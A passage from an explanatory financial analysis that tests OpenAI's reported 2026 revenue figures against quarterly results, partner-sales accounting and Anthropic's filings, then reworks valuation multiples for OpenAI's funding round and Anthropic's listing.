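| 20% | 22.5 | 45.5 |
| 50% | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| 65% | 51.4 | 16.6 |
| 84% | 112.5 | impossible |

The last row uses the 16% cut that Anthropic reportedly paid in 2025. At that rate, partners would have to sell $112.5 billion of OpenAI's services a year, far more than the $68 billion total. The 65% row uses the higher cut of 35% that Anthropic's fees for early 2026 imply. This scenario is arithmetically possible but hard to believe, because it leaves too little room for OpenAI's direct sales. Rolfes counts 55 million paying ChatGPT subscribers at the end of March, who would bring in about $13 billion a year at the standard $20 a month. Advertising and all the businesses that buy directly from OpenAI would then account for little more than $3 billion.

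If the gap comes from partner sales, OpenAI's partners must therefore keep a far larger share of each sale than Anthropic's do. That fits what is known about Microsoft, which would keep 80% of the revenue from its sales on the old terms and all of it on the new ones. With Axios's rounder figures of $70 billion and $50 billion, the partners' minimum cut rises to 29%, and the required partner sales rise to $20 billion if OpenAI keeps nothing, or $25 billion if it keeps 20%.

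Microsoft could conceivably be selling that much. Rolfes puts the annualized revenue of its whole AI business at $37 billion in the spring, up 123% in a year. Sales of $18 billion to $22.5 billion would be about half to three-fifths of that, which is a large share because Microsoft also sells AI products such as its Copilot assistants. But the business had presumably grown by September, which would make the share smaller.

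Several partners with different terms could also produce the gap. If Microsoft sold $15 billion of OpenAI's models and kept all the revenue, the remaining $3 billion would have to come from other partners. If those partners kept 16% of their sales, they would need to sell almost $19 billion. OpenAI had been free to sell through Amazon for only about five months by the end of September, so sales that large are unlikely, and most of the gap probably comes from Microsoft.

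If Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own account and pays OpenAI nothing for them, OpenAI could not record those sales as revenue under ASC 606, gross or net. A total that includes them would measure customer spending on OpenAI's models rather than OpenAI's revenue. This weakens the description of the higher figure as OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because Anthropic reports gross on sales where it considers itself the principal, with its own contracts and prices. The lower figure is the better one to compare with Anthropic's, after subtracting the partners' share from Anthropic's number.

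### The charge against Anthropic

OpenAI had been attacking Anthropic's method of counting revenue for months before its own figures came into question. In the staff memo that leaked in April, Dresser alleged that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was about $8 billion too high, according to Gizmodo. Dresser objected partly that Anthropic was "grossing up" the revenue it shared with Amazon and Google. Subtracting the $8 billion would have put Anthropic at about $22 billion, behind OpenAI's run rate of about $24 billion.

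Dresser also argued that OpenAI's metrics were closer to the standard a public company would have to meet, Morningstar reported. That argument is weaker now, because Anthropic has since become a public company while reporting gross revenue.

The prospectus makes it possible to check the size of the alleged overstatement. A reduction of $8 billion is 27% of $30 billion. If 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud partners, they accounted for $14.4 billion of the run rate and would have had to keep 56% of that for the overstatement to reach $8 billion. None of the reported fees is that high. Dresser may have been thinking of terms like OpenAI's with Microsoft. If partners kept 80% of their sales, $10 billion of sales through them would be enough to produce an $8 billion overstatement. That is a third of Anthropic's revenue, close to the actual share in 2024. This explanation is a guess,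 because no outlet has reported how OpenAI arrived at the number.

In September, an unnamed source familiar with Anthropic's finances responded, telling Axios that net reporting would lower the company's revenue by only 6% to 10%. The 2025 figures support this. About half of revenue came through cloud partners, and 16% of half is 8%. The $351 million in fees was 7.7% of the year's $4.585 billion in revenue.

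Partner fees for the first half of 2026 were about 17% of revenue, which is outside the range. The next table applies each rate to the $30 billion that Dresser disputed and to the $65 billion that Anthropic had reached by the end of July.

| Basis | Reduction | From $30 billion | From $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees in 2025 | 7.7% | $2.3 billion | $5 billion |
| Reply to Axios | 6% to 10% | $1.8 billion to $3 billion | $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion |
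| Fees in first half of 2026 | about 17% | $5 billion | $11 billion |
| Dresser's memo | 27% | $8 billion | $17 billion |

The 17% is best read as an upper limit, because net reporting removes a partner's cut only from sales in which the partner is the principal. Fees to a consultancy that recommends Claude, for example, would remain an expense. Even so, the figure in the reply looks too low for 2026 unless more than two-fifths of the fees went to partners that weren't the principal. The source may have relied on the 2025 accounts. Dresser's estimate still looks too high, but by less than the 2025 figures suggested. A reduction of $5 billion would have left Anthropic at about $25 billion in April, roughly level with OpenAI.

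By late summer, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI at all of these rates except Dresser's. At the other rates, Anthropic's July figure would be between about $54 billion and $61 billion on a net basis. OpenAI reached roughly $50 billion two months later. At Dresser's 27%, Anthropic's figure would be about $48 billion.

Even this comparison favors OpenAI, because OpenAI's revenue also includes money that it owes to a partner. Rolfes counts Microsoft's revenue share as one of OpenAI's costs rather than subtracting it from revenue. At 20%, the payments would come to $10 billion a year on revenue of $50 billion. Rolfes estimates that the charge in OpenAI's accounts was only about 5% of revenue in the first quarter because of the cap. Leaving the payments in revenue is sound accounting, because OpenAI is plainly the principal when it sells ChatGPT directly to a customer, whatever it later owes Microsoft.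 But the same reasoning applies to Anthropic, provided that it is the principal in its cloud sales. Anyone who wants to know how much each company keeps after paying its partners has to subtract Microsoft's share from OpenAI's revenue as well as Amazon's and Google's from Anthropic's.

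## Test the figure against other reported numbers

A reader who knew nothing about cloud contracts could still have questioned the $70 billion figure on 29 September, the day Axios published it. The article gave a growth rate, and the press had been reporting OpenAI's second-quarter revenue since August. Together, those two numbers were enough to show that the reported figures were inconsistent. The calculations below are the author's own unless credited to someone else.

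### Working back to June

OpenAI's revenue rose 18%, from $5.7 billion in January to March 2026 to $6.7 billion in April to June, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 18 August cited in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026). Multiplying the second-quarter figure by four gives an average annual pace of $26.8 billion for the quarter. Because revenue was growing, the pace at the end of June would have been somewhat higher.

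Mills reported that annualized revenue had grown 70% since the beginning of July. If it reached $70 billion, it was about $41 billion at the start of that month, more than 50% above the second quarter's average.

A late surge in sales cannot explain the difference. A run rate of $41 billion in June means revenue of about $3.4 billion that month, which leaves only about $1.6 billion each for April and May. OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month in March, so its sales would have had to fall by almost a fifth in April and then double in June. But the company told investors that its growth sped up after it launched new models in July, which was after the supposed jump.

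Mills wrote "more than 70%", so the true growth rate could have been higher and the starting run rate lower. But growing from a believable $28 billion to $70 billion would be a 150% increase, which nobody would describe as "more than 70%".

The lower figure passes the same test. If annualized revenue grew 77% to $50 billion, it started at about $28 billion, or $2.35 billion of revenue in June. That leaves $4.35 billion for April and May, a little under $2.2 billion each. Monthly sales would have risen from $2 billion in March to $2.35 billion in June, which is consistent with 18% growth for the quarter.

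### What people knew in July and August

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff at a meeting on 29 July that July's annual recurring revenue had exceeded that of the whole second quarter. CNBC obtained part of the meeting's transcript, which 赵 summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*. Friar's comparison only makes sense if it referred to the amount OpenAI had added to its run rate.

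If OpenAI's run rate rose from about $25 billion in early spring to $28 billion at the end of June, it grew by about $3 billion in the second quarter. Greg Brockman told staff that the run rate grew by more than 20% in July, which would be more than $5.6 billion on a base of $28 billion. That exceeds the second-quarter gain, so Friar's statement holds. If the run rate had instead reached $41 billion by the end of June, the second-quarter gain would have been $16 billion. July would have needed growth of about 39% to exceed that, nearly twice the rate Brockman mentioned.

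The same Chinese article cites an unsourced estimate that OpenAI's run rate was $42 billion at the end of June and therefore close to $60 billion a month later. But a steady rise from $25 billion to $42 billion would have produced second-quarter revenue of $8.4 billion, and OpenAI reported $6.7 billion. The estimate would make Axios's figure seem plausible, because adding 70% to $42 billion gives $71 billion.

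Bloomberg's report of 13 August contradicted the estimate too. According to 鲍's *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, Bloomberg reported that annualized revenue had already passed $40 billion, twice the level at the end of 2025. The next day, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) gave the figure as "more than $40 billion". Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*, published at about the same time, said it had "topped $40 billion". Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026), also from 14 August, implies that OpenAI had not quite reached $40 billion. Semafor and Benzinga both cite Bloomberg, so the different wording probably reflects loose paraphrase, and the articles amount to one piece of evidence.

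To get from $40 billion on 13 August to $70 billion at the end of September, OpenAI would have had to grow by 75% in 48 days, or about 42% a month. Reaching $50 billion would have required growth of 25%, or about 15% a month. The $40 billion may describe the end of July, since Brockman's message was about that month. In that case, OpenAI had two full months to grow, and the required rates fall to 32% and 12% a month. Even then, reaching $70 billion would have required growth well above July's, which OpenAI's executives were already presenting to staff as exceptional.

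Sacra, an investor-research site, reports that the run rate grew 35% between the end of June and mid-August. Starting from $28 billion, that gives $38 billion, close to the $40 billion reported in the press. Starting from $41 billion, it gives $55 billion, which no outlet reported. If the run rate grew 77% over the whole quarter, it would have grown only about 31% after mid-August, which would raise $40 billion to $52 billion.

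A small gap remains between $38 billion and "more than $40 billion". Rounding could explain it, and so could Microsoft revenue, which The Information's source said was included in the August figure. Sacra, however, says that OpenAI's annualized figures exclude Microsoft licensing revenue, so at least one of them is wrong about August. The disagreement concerns perhaps $2 billion or $3 billion, too little to support a figure of $70 billion.

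### The third-quarter result

On 10 November OpenAI told investors that its revenue for July to September was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported this first. Outsiders could then test the two September figures directly, because a quarter's revenue depends on the annualized rate at its start and end and on how that rate changes in between.

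Suppose annualized revenue rose steadily from $28 billion at the end of June to $50 billion at the end of September. It would have averaged $39 billion, which gives about $9.8 billion in revenue for the quarter. CNBC put the higher figure at $68 billion. With the same 77% growth, annualized revenue would have started at about $38 billion and averaged $53 billion, which gives about $13.3 billion for the quarter.

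These calculations treat a run rate as the pace on the last day of the month. If OpenAI instead multiplies the whole month's revenue by twelve, September's revenue was one-twelfth of the run rate, and the quarter's total is higher. The table shows both versions in billions of dollars.

| | Lower figure (28 to 50) | Higher figure (38 to 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate is the pace on the last day | 9.8 | 13.3 |
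| Run rate is the month's revenue times twelve | 10.7 | 14.5 |
| Revenue OpenAI reported | 10 | 10 |

The reported $10 billion falls between the two results for the lower figure and is at least $3 billion below both results for the higher one. The totals would change a little if the run rate followed a different path through the quarter. But three months at a constant $38 billion run rate would bring in $9.5 billion, so a run rate that began at $38 billion could hardly have grown if revenue was $10 billion.

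Friar gave the Wall Street Journal more detail that day, putting the run rate at about $50 billion, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, a Chinese summary of the interview. Business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and now made up half of the total, while consumer sales had risen 20%. If each half of the expected $10 billion in third-quarter revenue was $5 billion, second-quarter revenue was $2.5 billion from businesses and about $4.2 billion from consumers. The sum is about $6.7 billion, which matches the total the Journal had reported in August. This suggests that the numbers come from one consistent set of books, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because they all come from OpenAI.

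Anthropic is a useful control because it counts partner sales in full in both its accounts and its run rate. KSL reported that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.5 billion, which annualizes to $46 billion. In May, the middle month of that quarter, the company announced a run rate above $47 billion, close to the annualized figure.

### What the mismatch could mean

A failed test means that the run rate and the quarterly revenue measure different things, or that one of them is wrong. The test doesn't show which. OpenAI's higher figure would have failed if it included partners' sales in full, even if all those sales were real. It would also have failed if someone had annualized signed contracts or made a spreadsheet error. On 29 September, a careful reader could have concluded only that the $70 billion was not comparable with OpenAI's recognized revenue. People close to the company gave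 the explanation about partners nine days later.

The growth rates raise doubt about that explanation. If both September figures had grown by more than 70%, as the sources for each said, the partners' cut must have grown at nearly the same rate, from about $10 billion to $18 billion in three months. Microsoft's whole AI business had grown by 123% in the year to the spring, an average of 22% a quarter. If the partners' cut had also grown by 22%, it would have been almost $15 billion at the end of June, and the gross total would have risen by 58%, from $43 billion to $68 billion.

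Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models may also have jumped in July, since both companies were selling the same new models. Otherwise, the sources combined a gross total with a growth rate for net revenue, or somebody calculated the total by applying the growth rate to an old figure, as The Information's account suggests. In either of those cases, the $41 billion run rate for June was never a measured figure. The backward calculation would still be useful for showing that the reported numbers should not be combined.

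### Inference from a partner's records

The records of businesses that deal with a company can also help test its reported revenue. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, so dividing the payments by the percentage rate gives an estimate of that revenue. In November 2025 Ed Zitron, a writer who is sharply critical of the AI industry, used leaked figures to estimate the least that OpenAI could have earned.

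*Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog post that examines Zitron's reporting, quotes his revenue figure for the first half of 2025 as "a mere $2.27 billion". At the 20% rate given in press reports, that implies payments of about $454 million. Other outlets had reported revenue of $4.3 billion for the same six months. By April 2026 Zitron was writing that every story on OpenAI's revenue except his own "massively overinflates its sales".

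Zitron's earlier work supported the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2025, in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he collected every run rate the press had reported for OpenAI and estimated the months between by assuming steady percentage growth, an idea he credits to the writer Westin Lee. This gave revenue of about $5.27 billion for January to July. Subtracting $1 billion for July leaves $4.27 billion for the first half, almost exactly the figure that other outlets later reported. His estimate for 2024, $3.62 billion, was also close to the $3.7 billion in OpenAI's accounts.

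So one writer had two estimates for the same half-year, and one was nearly twice the other. Several things could have made the payments look small:

- The 20% may not have applied to all of OpenAI's revenue. Payments of $454 million are about 10.6% of $4.3 billion, so the rate would have had to cover roughly half of it.
- Microsoft may have recorded the payments after subtracting what it owed OpenAI for its own sales of OpenAI's models. A full 20% of $4.3 billion is $860 million. Microsoft would then have owed about $406 million, which at 20% implies sales of about $2 billion in six months, a believable amount for a business of Microsoft's size.
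- The payments may have lagged behind the sales. If they ran one quarter late, they covered October 2024 to March 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was about $3.1 billion on Zitron's run-rate method. A lag could therefore explain part of the difference but not all of it.

Nobody has confirmed any of these. The netting explanation needs the fewest coincidences, because money did flow in both directions under the contract.

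The audited accounts for 2025 settled the larger question. Zitron obtained them and shared them with the Financial Times, which verified them. They showed revenue of about $13 billion for the year. If only $2.27 billion of that had come in the first half, OpenAI would have needed $10.8 billion in the second. Six months at December's level would have brought in only $10.7 billion, so revenue from July onward would have had to exceed the year-end pace on average.

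Revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 is consistent with about $13 billion for the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that third-quarter revenue in 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier. That puts July to September 2025 at about $3.4 billion and leaves about $5.4 billion for the last three months of the year, just below the $5.7 billion of the following quarter. Zitron had argued that a $13 billion year would have required $8 billion in a single quarter.

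The blog post calls Zitron's account of inflated sales "complete hogwash". That is fair to the accusation but harsh on the method, since a minimum of $2.27 billion is compatible with actual revenue of $4.3 billion. Zitron's mistake was to treat the minimum as the total without knowing what the payments covered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was not exact either. Zitron recounts in *Premium* that Altman said in late 2025 that the year's revenue would be "well more" than $13 billion. The accounts put it at $13.07 billion.

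### Ranking the sources

The table ranks the main kinds of source from most to least trustworthy, based on how hard it would be to get away with reporting a false number.

| Kind of source | What stands behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Outside accountants check entries against contracts and payments | Revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025 |
| Statement by a named executive | The speaker's reputation, and liability for fraud if investors rely on it | Friar's $10 billion for the third quarter and run rate of about $50 billion |
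| Leaked company document | The company wrote it, but readers may lack the definitions | The $50 billion in papers seen by the Financial Times |
| Anonymous person | The reporter's judgment of the source | The $70 billion in September |

A figure can move up the table when a better source repeats it. The $50 billion run rate was leaked in October, and a named executive repeated it in November. The $70 billion figure has not moved up, because nobody has stated it under their own name or published a document that contains it.

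The ranking is a poor guide to whether a number answers the reader's question. OpenAI's audited accounts showed a loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, which Zitron put in his headline. About $30 billion of it was a charge for the rising value of rights that investors held before OpenAI restructured, according to a person who spoke to the Financial Times, and the loss without that charge was about $8 billion. An anonymous person supplied the context that made the audited number usable. Similarly, leaked records of payments to Microsoft led to a worse estimate of revenue than the anonymous reports of $4.3 billion.

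### A procedure for the next figure

1. Match the dates. In the summer of 2025 two newspapers put OpenAI's run rate at $12 billion and $13 billion within days of each other, which looked suspicious to Zitron. At the growth rate he had calculated, about 9.5% a month, a one-month difference in the underlying data would explain it.
2. Match the basis. Find out whether each number counts partners' sales gross or net, and whether it measures revenue or signed contracts. If the article does not specify, treat the basis as unknown.
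3. Work back from the growth rate. Divide the new run rate by one plus the growth, so that 77% growth means dividing by 1.77. The result is the pace at the start of the period.
4. Compare with the quarter. Multiply the previous quarter's revenue by four. For a growing company, the starting pace should be somewhat higher than that. A gap of 5% or 10% may be rounding or ordinary growth, while a gap of 50% needs an explanation before anyone uses the figure.
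5. Weigh the source. When two figures conflict and their dates and basis match, prefer the one with the stronger backing. Count several articles that repeat one leak as a single source.

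## Redo the valuation arithmetic

In September 2026, OpenAI sought to raise money at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. That was about 21 times the higher figure for its annualized revenue and 28 times the lower one. The first ratio is close to the one at which investors valued Anthropic in May, and the second is well above it.

### How a private company gets a valuation

A listed company's value changes with every trade in its shares, but a private company usually gets a new valuation only when it sells shares in a funding round. The company and the new investors agree on a price per share, and the valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares.

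Suppose a company with 100 million shares sells 20 million new ones at $10 each. Its pre-money valuation, before the new investment, is $1 billion. Adding the $200 million it raises gives a post-money valuation of $1.2 billion, and the new investors own a sixth of the company.

On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a round with $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The pre-money valuation was therefore $730 billion, and the new investors were due about 14% of the company. It hardly matters whether the autumn round's $1.4 trillion valuation was pre-money or post-money, because the $30 billion OpenAI wanted is only about 2% of it.

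Investors who put $20 billion into OpenAI at a $1.25 trillion valuation buy just 1.6% of the company, and the headline valuation applies the price they paid to every other share. But new investors in private companies usually get preferred shares, which give them first claim on the money if the company fails or is sold. Ordinary shares lack that protection and are probably worth less, which would make the headline valuation too high.

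### Why investors multiply revenue

Investors often value a mature company at a multiple of its profit. OpenAI makes no profit, so they use revenue as a stand-in for the profit they hope it will make later.

Suppose a company takes in $50 billion a year, and investors expect $400 billion in five years, a fifth of it profit. They also expect the company to be worth 25 times that $80 billion profit by then, or $2 trillion. Investors who want a return of 10% a year would pay about $1.24 trillion for it today, or about 25 times current revenue. If they expect only $250 billion of revenue, the same steps give $776 billion, or less than 16 times. A revenue multiple therefore depends on guesses about growth, profit margins and the return that investors want, and small changes in those guesses change it a lot.

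The table shows OpenAI's multiples in 2026.

| | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round closed in March | $852 billion | $24 billion | 35.5 |
| Price sought in September, lower figure | $1.4 trillion | $50 billion | 28 |
| Price sought in September, higher figure | $1.4 trillion | $68 billion | 20.6 |
| Reduced price, lower figure | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
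| Reduced price, higher figure | $1.25 trillion | $68 billion | 18.4 |

Even on the lower revenue figure, OpenAI sought a lower valuation per dollar of revenue in September than it got in March. At the March multiple, $50 billion of revenue would have meant a valuation of almost $1.8 trillion. Multiples normally fall as a company grows, because more of the growth that investors were paying for has already happened.

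Some investors divide by next year's expected revenue instead. OpenAI has told investors to expect $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. A $1.25 trillion valuation is 36 times expected revenue for 2026 but only 12 times for 2027.

The forecast for 2026 is believable. OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, and a fourth quarter at a steady pace of $50 billion a year would add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $35 billion. The 2027 forecast is much harder to meet. If annualized revenue starts the year at $50 billion and rises by the same amount each month, it has to reach $160 billion by December for the year's revenue to total $105 billion.

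### Multiples do not carry over from gross to net

The 20.6 multiple is based on gross revenue, while the $50 billion figure is net revenue. Multiplying them gives a valuation of $1.03 trillion, but the apparent $370 billion drop in OpenAI's value results from mixing the two measures.

The developer that sells $100 of AI service through a cloud partner pays the partner $16 and makes an operating profit of $34. If investors pay 20 times operating profit, the business is worth $680, which is 6.8 times its gross revenue of $100 and 8.1 times its net revenue of $84. Applying the gross multiple to net revenue gives a value of $571, which is $109 lower even though the customers and profit are the same.

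If OpenAI's two revenue figures describe the same business, 20.6 times $68 billion and 28 times $50 billion give the same valuation, about $1.4 trillion.

The $370 billion is an overpayment only for an investor who valued the extra $18 billion like ordinary OpenAI revenue, such as ChatGPT subscriptions. Microsoft appears to have stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models around April, so much of that $18 billion may bring OpenAI nothing. The right price by that investor's own multiple would be about $1.03 trillion.

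### Comparison with Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which gave OpenAI's investors a public price for its closest rival. Two days earlier, Anthropic had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 1.127 billion at $83, including 147 million that the underwriters, the banks handling the sale, had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026).

Reports of how much Anthropic's listing raised differ because they include different share sales. The offering raised $81 billion, or $93.5 billion with the underwriters' extra shares. Anthropic also sold shares privately at the same time, which brings the total to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

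Reports of Anthropic's valuation also differ. Most outlets put it at about $1.5 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion first expected, but *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. At $83 a share, these valuations imply about 18.1 billion and 15.7 billion shares. The larger count may include shares that Anthropic has promised to employees or noteholders but not yet issued.

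Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The offering raised the same amount by coincidence. Anthropic counts cloud partners' sales in full, so its run rate must be reduced to make it comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion. Partner fees were 7.7% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and about 17% in the first half of 2026, so the table uses these percentages as the lower and upper limits for the reduction.

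| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Annualized revenue as reported | $81 billion (gross) | $50 billion (net) |
| Multiple of that figure | 18.5 | 25 |
| Annualized revenue, net | $67 billion to $75 billion | $50 billion |
| Multiple of net annualized revenue | 20 to 22 | 25 |
| Third-quarter revenue times four, net | $56 billion to $63 billion | $40 billion |
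| Multiple of net quarterly pace | 24 to 27 | 31 |

OpenAI was therefore asking private investors to pay more per dollar of net revenue than Anthropic's shareholders had paid. At Anthropic's multiple of net revenue, OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. If Anthropic's valuation was only $1.3 trillion, that range falls to $870 billion to $970 billion, not far above the valuation investors paid in March.

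The premium disappears with the higher revenue figure. $1.25 trillion is 18.4 times $68 billion, almost the same as Anthropic's multiple of 18.5. A reader who still believed the September headline in late November would have thought the two companies were priced the same relative to revenue.

A premium for OpenAI is hard to justify by its growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI's grew nearly 50%. Since then Anthropic's run rate has kept rising, while OpenAI's was still about $50 billion at the end of November. A Wall Street Journal source cited by Landymore said the November figure was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for, which implies a target of about $62 billion. At that level, a $1.25 trillion valuation would have been 20 times revenue, in line with Anthropic's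 multiple.

Comparisons like this also go wrong when the price and the revenue come from different months. In April, Martin Peers of The Information argued that OpenAI looked overvalued because Anthropic had more annualized revenue ($30 billion against $24 billion) and a valuation of only $380 billion. That put Anthropic at less than 13 times revenue and OpenAI at 35.5 times. But investors had agreed on the $380 billion valuation in February, when Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion, according to Futurum Group. They had paid 27 times revenue. OpenAI was still more expensive, but by much less than the April comparison suggested.

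### Measures that survive the accounting choice

Cash flow, like operating profit, is the same under gross and net reporting. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic's was $567 million. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss was almost 24 times as large, but cautions that Anthropic's number comes from a regulatory filing and OpenAI's from press reports.

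The loss as a share of revenue would change under gross reporting. OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of its $10 billion in revenue. If gross reporting had increased that revenue by the ratio between the two September figures, revenue would have been $13.6 billion, and the same loss would have been 99 cents per dollar.

Gross margin can rise or fall depending on where the company books the partner's cut. Rolfes puts OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 at 33%, against an internal target of 46%. At 33%, a business with $50 billion of revenue has $16.5 billion of gross profit. Adding $18 billion of partner sales from which OpenAI keeps nothing raises revenue to $68 billion. If OpenAI books the partners' $18 billion as a selling expense, gross profit rises to $34.5 billion and the margin to 51%. If it books the $18 billion as a cost of providing the service, gross profit stays at $16.5 billion and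 the margin falls to 24%.

This choice doesn't affect operating results, but they still need interpretation. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its prospectus attributes the change mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An investor might reasonably ignore the donation charges but not the computing bill, which could recur whenever demand exceeds the capacity Anthropic has booked.

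Net profit is less useful here than it sounds. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to its financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That adjustment grew because investors valued the company more highly, which made its reported loss larger.

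### What a revenue multiple leaves out

A revenue multiple treats a company that breaks even like one that spends $2.35 for each dollar of revenue. The second company will have to sell more shares or borrow, which leaves today's shareholders with a smaller part of any future profit.

OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information that Radar Digital cites. In February, the company projected $25 billion and $57 billion for the same years. The two-year total has hardly changed, but more of it now falls in 2026.

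Projections to 2030 are much less certain. Rolfes puts OpenAI's cumulative cash burn through that year at about $665 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the same note. The February projections for 2026 and 2027 add up to $82 billion. That would leave $583 billion for 2028 through 2030, and OpenAI expects positive cash flow in 2030. Rolfes also puts committed spending on computing at $80 billion in 2028, far too little to produce a burn on that scale. The $665 billion may be total spending on computing over the period, much of which revenue would cover.

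OpenAI reportedly has about $750 billion of computing commitments and more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If the $130 billion is mostly cash, it would cover about three years of losses at the 2026 rate, so the company is in no immediate danger of running out of money. The commitments are the larger worry. In June, Rolfes counted about $1.2 trillion of infrastructure obligations but noted that the published figures overlap, which could explain why the newer $750 billion total is lower.

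Anthropic has committed even more, about $900.9 billion, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. But its commitments are 12 to 13 times its net annualized revenue, compared with 15 times for OpenAI. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it raised more in the listing.

Rolfes shows how to test a valuation without a revenue multiple, by working back from the price to the free cash flow (the cash left after all spending) that the company would need in 2030. If the company generates $100 billion of free cash flow that year and 3% more each year afterward, an investor who wants a 10% return would pay $100 billion × 1.03 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or about $1.47 trillion, at the end of 2030. Discounting that by 10% a year for five years gives $914 billion today, and the cash that OpenAI burns before 2030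 lowers the value further. Rolfes concludes that the March price of $852 billion requires $95 billion to $105 billion of free cash flow in 2030.

Scaled up proportionally, a price of $1.25 trillion requires cash flow of about $140 billion to $154 billion. Rolfes extrapolated from early 2026 results and estimated that OpenAI would have a cash outflow of $10 billion to $30 billion in 2030, on revenue of $90 billion to $120 billion. That revenue estimate now looks too low if OpenAI comes anywhere near its forecast of $105 billion for 2027. But the required cash flow would still exceed all of the revenue forecast for 2027.

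### The funding round from September to December

OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more but found too little demand. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that the company now wanted about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That cut the amount by a third and the valuation by 11%.

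Bloomberg reported on 6 November that OpenAI had received about $11 billion, and a source confirmed this to Reuters. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report that the total was $15 billion. The Financial Times still reported $11 billion on 1 December, describing it as the amount secured in a first close. The other $4 billion may have been pledged but not yet paid, but no outlet has explained the difference.

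By then OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and had moved its stock market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown any interest, and that it had taken "lots of arm twisting" to get existing investors to join. The list of expected participants fits the adviser's account. OpenAI had listed five of the six firms that Faisal names among its investors in March: MGX, Coatue, SoftBank, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. The sixth, Founders Fund, was not on the March list.

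Unlike new investors, existing shareholders have a reason to support the price, because a lower one would reduce the value of the shares they already own. The $11 billion is also less than 1% of $1.25 trillion. Someone's willingness to pay that price for a small stake is weaker evidence than Anthropic's sale of more than a billion shares to the public. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward AI improved.

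The round was still open on 6 December, when Qué!'s *El Financial Times enfría la ronda de financiación de OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not managed to complete the $20 billion.

### Did the higher figure affect the price?

One reading is that nothing was mispriced, because the investors negotiating with OpenAI already had the net figure, which was in the documents behind the Financial Times's October report. The $11 billion had arrived by 6 November, four weeks after newspapers everywhere had printed the lower figure, so those investors almost certainly knew they were paying 25 times revenue.

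The size of the price cut also supports this. If buyers had been paying 20.6 times revenue they believed was $68 billion, and then learned it was $50 billion, they should have insisted on a price about 26% lower. OpenAI lowered it by 11%, and other bad news can account for at least some of that. Shares in AI companies were falling, and investors complained to the Financial Times about how much cash OpenAI was using. After the listing, they could also point to Anthropic's disappointing valuation. One backer of both companies told the newspaper that the listing had hurt OpenAI more than anyone else.

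The other reading is that the asking price, and the public's idea of what OpenAI was worth, were based on the higher figure. Reuters attributed that figure to OpenAI. Mills's sources said investors wanted it for comparison with Anthropic, which would naturally include comparing prices. The two companies' multiples also nearly match. In May, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, 20.5 times its run rate of $47 billion, and OpenAI's $1.4 trillion is 20.6 times $68 billion.

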